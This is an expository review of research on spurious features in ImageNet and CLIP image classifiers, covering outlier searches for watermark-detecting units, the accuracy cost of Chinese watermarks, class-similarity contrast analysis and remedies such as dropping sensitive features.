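A watermark detector matters more if it changes the network's predictions. To see which classes the detectors might affect, Bykov and colleagues gave ResNet18 the synthetic images they had generated for the watermark units and recorded its predictions. The network mostly predicted "carton", "swab" (a kind of mop), "apron", "monitor" and "broom", often with high scores.

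Synthetic images generated to maximize the logits of these classes contained similar character-like patterns, resembling watermarks. This supports the earlier finding that images that activate the watermark units lead to these classes. The known problem with "carton" also appeared without anyone looking for it, which makes the findings for the other four classes more credible. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov and colleagues later added watermarks to images and confirmed that "monitor", "broom" and "apron" are affected in other networks too.

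Synthetic images are an indirect way to measure a unit's influence, because an image made for unit 154 also activates many other units. In ResNet18, the score of class $c$ is a weighted sum of the 512 activations $a_j$ plus a constant:

$$f_c(x) = b_c + \sum_{j=1}^{512} w_{cj}\, a_j(x)$$

If a watermark raises the activation of unit 154 by $\Delta$, this unit alone adds $w_{c,154}\,\Delta$ to the score for class $c$. Reading the weights $w_{c,154}$ would show, without any images, which classes the unit supports and which it counts against. Bykov and colleagues do not report these weights. One could test the unit's influence on predictions by setting its activation to zero on watermarked images and checking whether the predictions return to normal.

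### MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121

MobileNetV2, a small network designed to run on phones, has 1,280 channels in its feature-extractor layer. With the same settings as for ResNet18, LOF flagged 13 units. The synthetic images of four of them (397, 484, 806 and 1131) had patterns like Chinese characters.

The test with added characters revealed a group of highly sensitive units, clearly visible on the map. Bykov and colleagues count three flagged units in this group in the map's caption, but name four units with character-like patterns in the text. One of the four may be outside the group, or may look like a character detector without responding strongly to characters. The text does not give separate AUCs for the four units, so the difference is hard to resolve. Even with three flagged units, MobileNetV2 had the highest yield of the four searches.

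The feature-extractor layer of DenseNet121 has 1,024 channels. To save time, Bykov and colleagues used 150 optimization steps per image instead of 500. LOF, set to flag 1% of the channels, flagged 10. One of them, unit 768, detected Chinese characters, and its five nearest neighbours had similar synthetic images and high AUCs.

Unit 427, a detector of Latin text, appeared only when Bykov and colleagues raised the cut-off from 1% to 3.5%, which increased the list from 10 units to 35. They give no reason for choosing 3.5%. An auditor using the higher cut-off would have had to inspect 25 more units without knowing whether any of them was worth finding. Unit 427 may have ranked low partly because the optimization was shorter, since synthetic distances had agreed better with natural ones after more steps.

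Unit 427 had an AUC of 0.84 on images with added Latin letters, and its neighbours 733, 507 and 463 also had high AUCs. Unit 427 therefore responds to text, but it is not necessarily spurious, since text is a reasonable cue for some ImageNet classes. The evidence that unit 768 is spurious is stronger because it responds to Chinese writing, which has a natural connection with few ImageNet classes.

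### White backgrounds in CLIP

Bykov and colleagues searched the 2,048 channels of CLIP's last convolutional layer. They generated three images per unit with 512 steps each, and set the cut-off at 0.25%. LOF flagged six units: 631, 658, 838, 1666, 1865 and 1896.

Unit 1865 had the highest outlier score. Its synthetic images were mostly white, and the ImageNet images that activated it most had white backgrounds. Bykov and colleagues took these ImageNet images from OpenAI Microscope, a public collection of unit visualizations, so their interpretation relied on natural as well as synthetic images. They did not test the unit by changing the backgrounds of ordinary pictures, which would be easy to do by cutting out objects and placing them on white, grey and coloured backgrounds.

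Whether unit 1865 is spurious depends on how someone uses CLIP. CLIP learned to match images with captions, and a caption can correctly describe a picture as an object on a white background. But the unit could cause problems in a classifier built on CLIP. For example, if most training pictures of one product came from a catalogue, the classifier could learn to recognize the white background instead of the product.

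The other five flagged units seemed to detect rare but natural concepts, and Bykov and colleagues could not conclude that any of them was undesirable. They also found it hard to explain why these units were outliers.

By inspecting distinct groups on the map of the layer, Bykov and colleagues found 14 units for reptiles, 14 for Asian countries and regions, three for money and finance, two for fish and aquariums, and five for pornographic content. Units for neighbouring countries such as India, China and Japan were close together. None of these 38 units is among the six outliers that LOF flagged. Someone building a children's application might care more about the units for pornographic content than about white backgrounds, but would have found those units only by examining the map.

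None of the six flagged units was reported to be a watermark detector either, although Li and colleagues found that Chinese watermarks make CLIP more likely to recognize cartons. One possible explanation is that CLIP has many units that respond to text, because web images often contain writing that matches their captions. A watermark detector would then have many close neighbours and would not be unusual.

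### How often a flagged unit was spurious

The table shows how many units the method flagged, how many looked suspicious to Bykov and colleagues, and how many they confirmed by adding characters to images.

| Network | Units in layer | Cut-off | Flagged | Suspicious on inspection | Confirmed with added characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 1% | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 1% | 13 | 4 | 3 or 4 |
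| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 1% | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 3.5% | 35 | 2 | 2 |
| CLIP ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.25% | 6 | 1 | Not tested |

At the initial cut-offs, the four searches flagged 35 units, of which seven (20%) looked suspicious. Bykov and colleagues write that outliers "often correspond to undesired and spurious concepts", but "often" overstates a rate of one in five. For DenseNet121 at the higher cut-off, two of the 35 flagged units (about 6%) looked suspicious.

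These figures don't measure the method's precision, the share of flagged units that really are spurious. Bykov and colleagues mostly did not test the other 28 units for anything except text. A unit that detects image borders or a camera's colour cast would count as unconfirmed in the table, even though an auditor would want to find it. The true precision could therefore be well above 20%. It could also be lower, because the white-background unit may be legitimate in CLIP and one of the MobileNetV2 units may not be a strong character detector.

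The ResNet18 result is unlikely to be luck. Six units picked at random from the 512 would have a 1.2% chance of including unit 154, the most sensitive to watermarks, and about an 8% chance of including at least one of the seven reported watermark units. But this comparison covers only one network, and the researchers recognized the artifact after seeing the list. A fairer test would have people judge flagged and randomly chosen units without knowing which were which.

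Recall, the share of spurious units that the search flags, is even harder to estimate, because it requires knowing about the units the search missed. In ResNet18, LOF flagged only one of the seven units in the watermark group. Similar units can lower one another's LOF scores, which may explain why LOF missed the other six.

Looking at the neighbours of unit 154 recovered the other six units in its group. The outlier detector therefore needs to catch only one member of a group, and the EA distance can be used to find the rest. This worked in all three ImageNet networks and may be the most useful result of the case studies. A short list of outliers is also a poor basis for deciding which units to remove, because removing only unit 154 would leave most of the group in place.

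*Mark My Words* gives another reason to suspect that the search missed some units. Bykov and colleagues applied the same 998 images to 20 networks, but scored each unit by

$$d = \max(A,\; 1 - A)$$

where $A$ is its AUC. This counts a unit that watermarks reliably switch off as well as one that they switch on. Several units in ResNet18's feature-extractor layer had a $d$ above 0.95. Since the highest AUC in *DORA* was 0.94, some of these units are probably ones that watermarks suppress, although the characters were random and the two tests may differ slightly for that reason. Inspecting top-activating inputs would not reveal such units.

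Even a complete count of watermark units would give the recall only for watermarks. Measuring recall for all spurious concepts would require a list of every artifact the network had learned, which is what the search is meant to provide.

### Persistence after fine-tuning

Developers often adapt ImageNet networks to medical images, where a text detector has little legitimate use. Bykov and colleagues tested whether such detectors survive retraining by fine-tuning DenseNet121, allowing all its pretrained weights to change, on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays labelled with several possible findings. The resulting classifier worked reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.88 for diagnosis on the 200 validation images.

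Both units still detected text after fine-tuning. On the photographs with added Latin letters, the AUC of unit 427 fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Under the same rough assumption of normal distributions, the letters raised its activation by 1.4 standard deviations before fine-tuning and 1.2 afterwards. Unit 768 behaved similarly with Chinese characters, and its synthetic images still showed character-like patterns. Both units were still outliers when Bykov and colleagues ran DORA on the fine-tuned network, so an auditor could have found them without the original network or the X-rays.

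The response to Chinese characters may persist because fine-tuning changes weights only to reduce errors on the new images. If the characters never appear on the X-rays, a unit's response to them causes no errors, so nothing in the training specifically removes it. Bykov and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they report only one fine-tuned network.

The experiment shows that the units can still detect text, but not that the classifier uses text to make diagnoses, since the final layer might give both units weights near zero. The test images were ordinary photographs, so the experiment also did not measure how the units respond to letters on an X-ray. A researcher could test for an effect on diagnosis by adding letters to X-rays and measuring how the predictions change, then repeating the test with the two units set to zero. The risk is realistic, because text-like annotations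 did cause errors in the COVID-19 classifier that Kauffmann and colleagues built, but Bykov and colleagues did not show that text affects diagnoses in this classifier.

*Mark My Words* comes closer to showing an effect on a new task. Bykov and colleagues kept the weights of DenseNet-161, a larger relative of DenseNet121, fixed and trained a new final layer to classify photographs from Caltech-256, another dataset of everyday objects. Some of the new logit units became sensitive to Chinese watermarks. When the researchers left out the 0.5% of features most sensitive to watermarks (about 11 of 2,208) and retrained the final layer, this sensitivity fell significantly. Leaving out up to 10% of the features had no significant effect on accuracy.

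Watermarks had therefore been affecting the new classifier's class scores, and much of that effect came through a few units. It isn't clear how often this changed the predicted class, since a watermark can raise a score without making it the highest. The researchers chose which units to leave out by using images with added watermarks, not outlier scores. Leaving out units chosen this way is an effective remedy for a known artifact, and DORA would help by suggesting which artifact to test for.

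### Later use and independent evidence

Pahde and colleagues later applied DORA to a ResNet50 melanoma classifier and found units for rulers and white hair. They searched the output of the third of the network's four main groups of layers, whereas Bykov and colleagues had used the last layer before the class scores. Rulers are a plausible shortcut because they often appear beside malignant lesions in this dataset. When Pahde and colleagues compared the same layer's units by their relevance to predictions, the outliers they highlighted again included units for rulers, but the others were for a bluish tint instead of white hair.

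Pahde and colleagues did not report how many units they inspected, so their experiment provides no estimate of precision. They also use Bykov and colleagues' term for natural top-activating inputs, so they may have searched with real skin images instead of synthetic ones. They warn that an outlier can be a valid medical feature that the network rarely needs, and that a domain expert has to decide which outliers are spurious. Anyone can see that Chinese characters in an ImageNet image are not part of a broom, but it takes medical knowledge to decide whether a bluish tint comes from the camera or the lesion.

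Evidence that ImageNet networks learn watermark detectors also comes from a group that did not use DORA. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, redesigned the units of several networks to make their activations easier to explain. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs $x$ by weights $w$ and adds up the results, which gives $\|w\|\,\|x\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two lists of numbers. A B-cos unit fixes the length of $w$ at 1 and raises the cosine to a power $B$:

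$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|^B\,\text{sgn}(\cos\theta)$$

The sign function sgn keeps negative values negative. With $B = 2$, an input at 60 degrees to the weights produces a quarter of the maximum response instead of half, so a unit responds strongly only to inputs that closely match its weights. For any one image, the calculations up to a given unit reduce to a single weighted sum of the pixel values. Displaying the weights of that sum as a picture shows what activated the unit.

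In a B-cos version of DenseNet-121, Böhle and colleagues found several units that responded mainly to watermarks. They inspected the 500 images that most activated one of these, unit 341, and found that it consistently responded to text, either in the scene or laid over the photograph. The images came from only a fraction of ImageNet's classes, so text was a useful clue to the class, which helps explain why the network learned to detect it.

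Böhle and colleagues found these units without an outlier detector, by looking at units with especially high activations and displaying the part of each image responsible. This gives more direct evidence about the cause of an activation than a synthetic image does, but it requires natural images and a network trained with the special units from the start. DORA works on networks that others have already trained. The two studies used different versions of the architecture, so their agreement suggests that watermark detectors result from training on ImageNet rather than from a peculiarity of one network.

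All the outlier searches described here used convolutional networks. Bykov and colleagues included two vision transformers, ViT and BEiT, when they compared EA distances with human categories, but did not search either one for outliers. Both transformers were among the 20 networks in *Mark My Words*, all of which Bykov and colleagues describe as sensitive to watermarks. It is less clear whether DORA would find the units responsible, because synthetic images made for individual units captured the features behind a standard transformer's predictions much less reliably than those behind ResNet-18's. A first test could search for outliers using natural inputs from images with added watermarks, then repeat the search with synthetic inputs to see whether the same units stand out.

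## Artifacts that many classes share

DORA looks for units that differ from the rest of their layer, so it can miss an artifact that affects many units at once. LOF, for example, compares each unit with its nearest neighbours, so it stops flagging a tight group once the group is large enough to fill that neighbourhood. Later measurements suggest that Chinese watermarks are an artifact of this kind, because they change the scores of many ImageNet classes besides "carton". But a shared artifact makes the affected classes more alike, so a researcher can search for suspiciously similar classes instead of unusual units.

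### How many classes respond to watermarks

In *Mark My Words*, their survey of March 2023, Bykov and colleagues tested every logit unit in 20 networks trained on ImageNet. They made four versions of the photographs from their earlier test by adding random Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits. For each version, they calculated how well every unit separated marked images from clean ones, then averaged each class's AUC over the 20 networks.

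The highest averages were clearly higher for Chinese characters than for other kinds of text. Chinese characters raised the scores of classes with no natural link to writing, including "broom", "apron" and "safe", while other text mostly affected classes in which writing is normal. The 20 networks have different designs but learned from the same images, so a class's high average probably comes from those images.

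The scores of other classes reliably fell when Chinese characters appeared, but not when the other kinds of text did. Training may have produced these responses because a watermark that is evidence for "carton" is also evidence against most other classes. A falling score can also change the network's answer, since the network chooses the class with the highest score.

In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were susceptible to Chinese watermarks. This number depends heavily on how strongly a class had to respond to be counted, which Bykov and colleagues do not state in the text. A later experiment, described below, counted only logit units with an AUC above 0.9 and found 21 in GoogLeNet and 22 in DenseNet-161. The survey's count is higher partly because it included classes whose scores fall, and presumably also because it used a lower cut-off. If scores are roughly normally distributed,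 an AUC of 0.9 means that the characters raise a score by about 1.8 standard deviations, while an AUC of 0.7 requires a rise of only 0.7 standard deviations. A low cut-off would include classes whose scores shift slightly, perhaps just because the text covers part of the picture.

Even the stricter counts exceed 20, the neighbourhood size that Bykov and colleagues used for LOF. If the 21 units in GoogLeNet formed a tight group, each would have 20 similar neighbours, so LOF would rate it as normal. They probably don't form such a group, because each also responds strongly to its own kind of object, but their similarity would still make them harder to flag.

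The survey also found many watermark-sensitive units in the feature-extractor layers. GoogLeNet, DenseNet-161 and ResNet-18 each had several that separated watermarked from clean images almost perfectly. Every unit in these layers contributes to all 1,000 class scores, with a separate weight for each class, so a few watermark detectors can affect hundreds of classes. An artifact may therefore affect many classes but still be rare among the hidden units, where DORA could find it.

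### The cost in accuracy

The watermark that lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 27 points in the test by Li and colleagues was the Chinese word for "shortcut", written three times in half-transparent white across the middle of the picture. Some of the drop could come from the text covering the object. Li and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50 with other texts to see how much the content matters.

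| Text of the watermark | Overall accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy gained on "carton" (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Shortcut" three times in Chinese | 26.6 | 40 |
| The numbers one to six in Chinese | 6.1 | 22 |
| "Shortcut" in Japanese | 2.7 | 18 |
| "Shortcut" twice in Korean | 12.3 | 34 |
| "Shortcut" in English | 6.4 | 8 |
| The letters a to l | 5.5 | 4 |
| "Shortcut" in Arabic | 7.8 | 4 |

The two Chinese texts both have six characters, but the one made of numbers lowers accuracy less than a quarter as much as the other. Li and colleagues suggest that the numbers have less effect because their simpler shapes look less like the watermarks in the training images. Complex characters also cover slightly more of the picture, though probably not enough to explain a fourfold difference. The figures for "carton" are less precise because the validation set has only 50 images of the class, so a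 gain of 4 points corresponds to two images.

"Carton" doesn't seem to account for all the errors. When the watermark appears, the average probability that ResNet-50 assigns to "carton" across the validation images rises by 7.6 percentage points, while accuracy falls by 26.7 points. These numbers are not directly comparable, since an image can be classified as "carton" with a probability well below 100%, but the gap suggests that other classes also gain from the watermark, which agrees with the survey.

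A small overall loss can hide a strong effect on one class. Li and colleagues tested a large vision transformer trained first to fill in missing parts of images and then to classify them. The watermark reduced its overall accuracy by only 3.5 points but raised its accuracy on "carton" by 30 points, compared with 40 for ResNet-50. An auditor who measured only overall accuracy might conclude that the transformer barely used the watermark.

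### A second watermark

Chinese text is not the only watermark that ImageNet networks have learned. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, found one in the class "granny smith", a green apple. They started from a photograph $x_0$ of something else and searched for a small change that would make the network as confident as possible in a target class $k$:

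$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x} \; \log p(k \mid x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left(\sum_i |x_i - x_{0,i}|^{1.5}\right)^{1/1.5} \le \epsilon$$

Here $p(k \mid x)$ is the probability the network assigns to the class, $x_i$ is one colour value of one pixel, and $\epsilon$ limits the total change. An exponent of 2 spread changes over the whole picture, and an exponent of 1 turned a few pixels extreme colours, so Boreiko and colleagues chose 1.5 as a compromise. The search needs a network trained to resist adversarial examples, because with an ordinary network it produces changes that raise the probability without showing anything recognizable.

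When the target was "granny smith", marks resembling text kept appearing in the pictures. Boreiko and colleagues then looked through the roughly 1,300 training images of the class and found watermarks on 90, including 53 from the picture agency iStockphoto. The iStockphoto watermarks were on only about 4% of the class's images, but no other class seemed to have so many watermarks of a single kind.

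They tested the finding by adding an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark to the test images. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet50 fell from 76.0% to 62.3%. Its precision on "granny smith", the share of images given this label that showed the apple, fell from 90.3% to 53.2%. A much more accurate network, also trained on a private collection of 300 million images, lost only 2.5 points of overall accuracy, but its precision on the class fell from 90.3% to 68.3%.

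Yet very few of ResNet50's new errors were in favour of the apple class. The reported percentages fit a test set with 30 Granny Smith images, in which case the number of other images that ResNet50 labelled "granny smith" rose from 3 to 22. If every class had 30 test images, the 13.7-point loss of accuracy would mean about 4,100 more misclassified images. Boreiko and colleagues attribute the wider loss to the lines in the watermark, which resemble features of classes such as "bow", "safety pin" and "reel". A watermark can thus affect a class because the training images contained it or because it looks like the object. The loss of accuracy on watermarked images includes both effects, so it overstates how much the network learned from watermarks.

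The same search revealed another artifact without using any images of the affected class. Pictures changed towards "white shark" gained grids, while those changed towards "tiger shark" gained a shark. Many white shark training images show parts of the cage that protects the photographer.

### Text in newer networks

Newer networks that learn from captioned images are also sensitive to text, although the cause may be different. *From What to How* (2025) tested several sizes of CLIP, classifying images either by matching them with written class names or by training a linear classifier on CLIP's image features. The tests measured how well each method separated true images of a class from misleading ones, including examples of 50 artifacts already known in ImageNet. Matching with class names was more robust to spurious correlations, but it did significantly worse when images contained misleading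 text or when a class name had several meanings. Larger versions of CLIP did better.

*SwordBench* (2026) measured the effect of written class names on three newer networks. Overlaying the word "husky" on pictures of cats reduced accuracy by 42% for CLIP and 16% for SigLIP, both trained on captioned images. Overlaying "church" on pictures of goldfish reduced accuracy by 24% for CLIP and 12% for SigLIP. Neither word affected DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. *SwordBench* suggests that networks trained with captions learn to read text in images, whereas nothing in DINOv2's training encourages this.

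These losses are not typical, because the benchmark includes only pairs of classes and words with especially large effects and has only 50 test images for each class. Its final classifiers were also trained on images labelled with their own class names, which made the classifiers more sensitive to text. But DINOv2's classifier was trained the same way, so its result is good evidence that the captions matter.

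The meaning of the word seems to matter in CLIP, since "husky" is one of the possible answers, whereas random Chinese characters were enough to affect the older ImageNet networks. A test that adds only random characters could therefore underestimate how much text affects CLIP, so a researcher would need to test class names as well.

### Leaving out the sensitive features

Developers who reuse an ImageNet network can leave out its most watermark-sensitive units before training a new final layer. Bykov and colleagues tested this with DenseNet-161 and Caltech-256, trying ten shares of dropped units, from none to half. Dropping 0.5% of the units substantially reduced the new classes' sensitivity to watermarks, and dropping up to 10% did not significantly reduce accuracy. As the share grew, the AUCs of the new classes moved closer together, so fewer classes responded strongly in either direction.

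A short calculation shows why removing so few units can help, and why some sensitivity may remain. If a watermark changes the activation of unit $j$ by $\Delta_j$ and the new layer gives that unit the weight $w_{cj}$ for class $c$, the class score changes by

$$\Delta f_c = \sum_{j \notin S} w_{cj}\, \Delta_j$$

where $S$ is the set of units left out. Removing the units with the largest changes removes the largest terms. But about 2,200 smaller terms remain, and these can still add up. The new layer also chooses its weights after the removal, so if watermarks accompany a class in the new training images, training can still exploit whatever trace of them the other units carry. Caltech-256 tested the easier situation, in which the sensitivity came from the old network and probably had little use in the new task.

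A unit that detects watermarks well also isn't necessarily one that affects predictions. *SwordBench* illustrates the difference with another remedy, which removes a direction in the features instead of individual units. If $h$ is the list of features for an image and $v$ is a direction of length 1 that represents the watermark, the corrected features are

$$\bar{h} = h - (v \cdot h)\, v$$

For SigLIP and the cats marked "husky", the benchmark compared several ways of choosing $v$. A standard linear classifier detected the watermark with a score of 0.89 out of 1, but removing its direction left 39% of the accuracy loss. A method based on the differences between marked and clean copies of the same images scored only 0.51 on detection, but removing its direction left only 4% of the loss. The original loss was about eight test images, so the two methods differ by only a few images. The result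 still suggests that a developer should measure how removing a direction changes predictions instead of relying on detection scores.

Another option is to retrain only the final layer on watermarked images. Li and colleagues did this with ResNet-50, adding random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters to images of every class so that the characters no longer predicted any class. The drop in accuracy caused by the watermark shrank from 25.4 to 5.8 points, while accuracy on clean images changed by at most 0.1 point. The watermark's boost to accuracy on "carton" fell from 30 points to 14, so the connection weakened but did not disappear.

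Reducing one shortcut can strengthen another. When Li and colleagues trained the layer on images with altered textures, the network relied less on texture, but its gain on "carton" rose from 30 points to 36. To address several shortcuts together, they trained a separate final layer for each kind of altered image, one for unaltered images, and another classifier to set how much weight each layer gets. This reduced the gain on "carton" to 10 points and also reduced reliance on texture and background. All these remedies require knowing the artifact beforehand.

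### Searching for classes that are too similar

Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis, a 2023 method, searches for unknown artifacts by finding units that respond similarly even though their classes differ in meaning. A broom and a safe, for example, have little in common, so the network's units for them should respond to different images. If the two units nevertheless have a small EA distance, something else must connect them. Watermarks are a likely cause in this case, since they raise the scores of both classes.

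The method assigns every pair of classes a contrast score. The EA distance measures how similarly the two units respond, and the Wu-Palmer distance measures how far apart the class names are in the WordNet hierarchy. The two distances have different scales, so the method replaces each by its percentile among all pairs, written as a number from 0 to 1. If $P_C$ is the percentile of the distance in meaning and $P_F$ is the percentile of the EA distance, then

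$$\text{fsc}(i, j) = P_C\big(d_C(c_i, c_j)\big) - P_F\big(d_F(f_i, f_j)\big)$$

Suppose two classes are further apart in meaning than 90% of pairs, but further apart in EA distance than only 2%. Their score is 0.90 − 0.02, or 0.88. The score would be near 0 for two breeds of dog, which are close by both measures, and for a dog and a teapot if they are far apart by both. A person then examines the pairs with the highest scores.

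The number of suspicious pairs grows quickly as an artifact spreads to more classes, because each affected class can form a pair with every other. Five classes that share a watermark form 10 pairs, and 21 classes form 210. Sharing therefore gives this search more chances to reveal an artifact, but it makes LOF less likely to flag one. An artifact confined to one class, as the iStockphoto watermark nearly is, forms no suspicious pairs.

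The method's developers described each unit by ten natural images. They divided the 50,000 validation images into ten blocks of 5,000 and took the image from each block that activated the unit most strongly. None of the carton images in the validation set has the Chinese watermark, but images from other classes evidently do, because the developers later found watermarks among the top-activating images.

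### A test with known watermark pairs

The developers tested the method on GoogLeNet and DenseNet-161, using watermarks as the ground truth. They counted a class as sensitive if its unit separated watermarked images from clean ones with an AUC above 0.9. Each network had 499,500 pairs of classes. GoogLeNet had 21 sensitive classes, so 210 of its pairs consisted of two sensitive classes. DenseNet-161 had 22, which gave 231 such pairs.

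The known pairs had higher contrast scores than the other pairs in both networks, and the difference was statistically significant. This test alone is little evidence of how useful the method is, because even a small difference can be significant with half a million pairs. The pairs are also not independent, since each sensitive class appears in 20 or 21 of the known pairs.

In practice, it matters more how many known pairs a person would find near the top of the list. The developers kept the 2.5% of pairs with the smallest EA distances, at most about 12,500 pairs, and then ranked these by their contrast scores.

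| Pairs examined from the top | Known pairs in GoogLeNet (of 210) | Known pairs in DenseNet-161 (of 231) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 38 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 52 | 42 |

Examining 10,000 pairs, or 2% of the total, would uncover 25% of the known pairs in GoogLeNet and 18% in DenseNet-161. A random selection of the same size would contain only four or five known pairs. Most of this improvement comes from the EA distance. The 12,500 closest pairs in GoogLeNet contain at least the 52 known pairs in the table, about ten times as many as chance would produce. The top 10,000 contain known pairs at about 12 times the random rate, so ranking by contrast improved the result by a factor of at most 1.25. A list this long could hardly show a larger benefit, because it includes about four-fifths of the candidates.

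The shorter lists show more clearly what the ranking adds. In GoogLeNet, the first 5,000 pairs contain 38 known pairs and the next 5,000 contain 14. In DenseNet-161, the figures are 32 and 10. The contrast score therefore moves watermark pairs up the list. But it failed at the very top for DenseNet-161, where the first 1,000 pairs contained no known pairs, although a random sample of 1,000 candidates would have contained about three.

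The use of WordNet may explain this failure. All the candidates have an EA percentile between 0 and 0.025, so this part of the score hardly varies and the ranking depends almost entirely on distance in meaning. About 400 of ImageNet's classes are animals, so nearly half of all pairs combine an animal with something else, and most of these pairs are far apart in WordNet. The known watermark classes include household objects such as cartons, brooms and aprons, which are closer to one another. An animal and an object that merely look alike will therefore usually rank above pairs of these household objects.

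The choice of images probably limits the search as well. A block of 5,000 validation images contains five from each class on average, and a logit unit usually responds most strongly to its own class. The top ten images for "broom" could all show ordinary brooms even if a watermark raised the scores of all the other pictures. Smaller blocks would often contain no brooms, so other influences could appear, but they would also contain fewer watermarks. The developers did not report results for other block sizes.

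The test cannot measure the method's precision, because the pairs without watermarks may share other artifacts. The developers therefore examined the highest-ranked pairs in one network by hand.

### What connected the classes in DenseNet-161

For the inspection, the developers used a stricter limit and kept only the 1% of pairs with the smallest EA distances, about 5,000 pairs. They then examined the 1,000 of these with the highest contrast scores, which took about three hours, an average of 11 seconds per pair.

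The developers attributed 32% of the pairs to objects that often appear together, 12.3% to shared backgrounds and 2.6% to a shared unnatural factor. By this count, 46.9% of the pairs reflected connections that the network's makers probably didn't intend. The developers caution that several causes often act together, so assigning one cause to each pair is a simplification.

Many of the other pairs simply looked alike. The units for "snow leopard" and "crossword puzzle" both responded to black-and-white patterns, and "geyser", "volcano", "steam locomotive" and "cannon" shared clouds of smoke or steam. WordNet classifies things by what they are, not by how they look, so the method will always produce false alarms of this kind. The developers consider this the method's main limitation.

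"Plate" and "Dungeness crab" were one pair of objects that appear together, because the pictures that most activated the crab unit showed cooked crabs on plates. "Snowmobile", "ski" and "shovel" shared a snowy background. "Tiger" and "tiger cat" were similar because the dataset mislabels some pictures of tigers as tiger cats, a striped breed of cat. Someone could correct these labels, but snow around a snowmobile is not an error and may even help the network recognize snowmobiles in new photographs.

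The units for "safe", "scale", "apron", "backpack", "carton" and "swab" were also similar, because their top-activating images contained watermarks in Chinese characters. In the earlier test, this network's top 1,000 pairs included no known watermark pairs. The stricter limit on EA distance may have let them appear by removing pairs that were far apart in meaning but only loosely connected in the network. Some of the six classes may also have missed the AUC of 0.9 that the earlier test required.

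### Children and rocking chairs

The inspection also found connections that its developers believe nobody had reported. The unit for "diaper" was unexpectedly similar to the unit for "rocking chair", and the top-activating images for both showed young children. Many of the training images of rocking chairs show children sitting in them, without visible diapers. ImageNet has no class for children, so a network can't label them, but it can use them as evidence for the classes in which they often appear.

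The diaper and rocking chair pair had a contrast score of 0.35. Because its EA percentile was at most 0.01, its percentile for distance in meaning must have been about 0.35, so nearly two-thirds of all pairs were further apart in WordNet. The pair stood out because classes with such similar units usually have much closer meanings, not because the two objects are an extreme mismatch.

To check the connection, the developers pasted a picture of a child onto a picture of a chair. The network's prediction shifted towards "rocking chair". This is stronger evidence than the shared images alone, because the edit added a child and left the chair unchanged. But the developers show only examples and don't report how often the shift occurs. They also don't compare the child with an adult or a pet pasted in the same place, so they can't rule out that the network responds to anyone sitting in the chair.

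Fishermen had a similar effect. The unit for "reel" was close to the units for two fish, "coho" and "barracouta", and many training images of these classes show people fishing. Given a picture of a fisherman without a fish, the network confidently predicted a fish.

The effects of children and fishermen suggest that an auditor might first look for people and objects that are common in the photographs but missing from the list of classes. These can influence several classes at once, and an auditor would not learn of them from the list.

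### Do better networks have fewer connections?

The developers also measured how strongly the classes were connected in 78 ImageNet networks. In a network without any connections, each unit would be indifferent to the others' top-activating inputs, so every pair would have an EA distance of $1/\sqrt{2}$. They measured how far a network departs from this ideal by

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i \neq j} \left(d_{ij} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^2}$$

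Networks with higher accuracy generally had lower values, so their class units were less connected. This fits the finding that larger networks lost less accuracy on watermarked images. But the measure doesn't distinguish a shared watermark from the natural similarity between two dog breeds, and it also counts units that suppress each other. A network could lower its value by separating similar breeds more sharply while still using watermarks to recognize "carton", as the large transformer tested by Li and colleagues did.

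### The need for names and a hierarchy

Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis requires knowing every unit's concept in advance and having a way to measure the distance between concepts. This restricts it to logit units, which have class names. The hidden units that DORA examines have no names, so Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis can show that two classes share an influence but not which hidden units it comes from. A researcher could first use this analysis to find the affected classes, then use DORA to examine the feature-extractor units with large weights for all of those classes.

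A hierarchy is easy to obtain for everyday objects, because WordNet contains most of their names. For a classifier of skin lesions or machine faults, an expert might have to supply the distances. The hierarchy must also be free of the correlations that the search is meant to reveal. Word2Vec, for example, learns from the contexts of words, so it might place "diaper" near "rocking chair" because both appear in texts about babies. The contrast would then be smaller.

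The method will also miss any shared factor that none of the 50,000 validation images contain. *WASP* (2024), which searches a classifier's weights for spurious concepts, raises a similar objection to methods that examine a network's mistakes on validation images, which may not reveal everything the network has learned. It also points out that searching the training data alone can turn up correlations that the network never uses, for instance because the class itself was easier to learn.

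Searching a classifier's weights doesn't require pictures that happen to show the artifact. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Paduraru et al. have since applied such a search to networks trained on images and text, including CLIP and SigLIP2. Some of the concepts they found reduced ImageNet accuracy by up to 95%. This is the most extreme result, but it shows that spurious concepts can still cause severe failures in networks much newer than those in the watermark survey.

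## Asking people to judge a unit by its top images

One way to find spurious features is to start from a class, find the units that contribute most to its score, and ask people whether the feature in each unit's top images belongs to the object. An outlier detector, by contrast, picks out units that look unusual, whether or not they affect the network's answers. Two projects applied the class-based method to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found hundreds of spurious features. In experiments with planted artifacts, however, people often fail to notice an artifact that is subtle or that nobody has told them about.

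### Five units for every class

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, worked with a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Heatmaps and synthetic images from such a robust network are easier for people to interpret. Its feature-extractor layer has 2,048 units, far too many to inspect for every class, so they ranked the units by importance:

$$I_{cj} = w_{cj}\,\bar{a}_{cj}$$

Here $\bar{a}_{cj}$ is the average activation of unit $j$ over the training images that the network assigns to class $c$, and $w_{cj}$ is the weight that connects the unit to the class score. The importance is the unit's average contribution to the class score. Singla and Feizi kept the five most important units for each class. An earlier method chose units that predicted the network's mistakes. That method can miss a spurious feature, because a network can rely on one and still classify every training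 image correctly.

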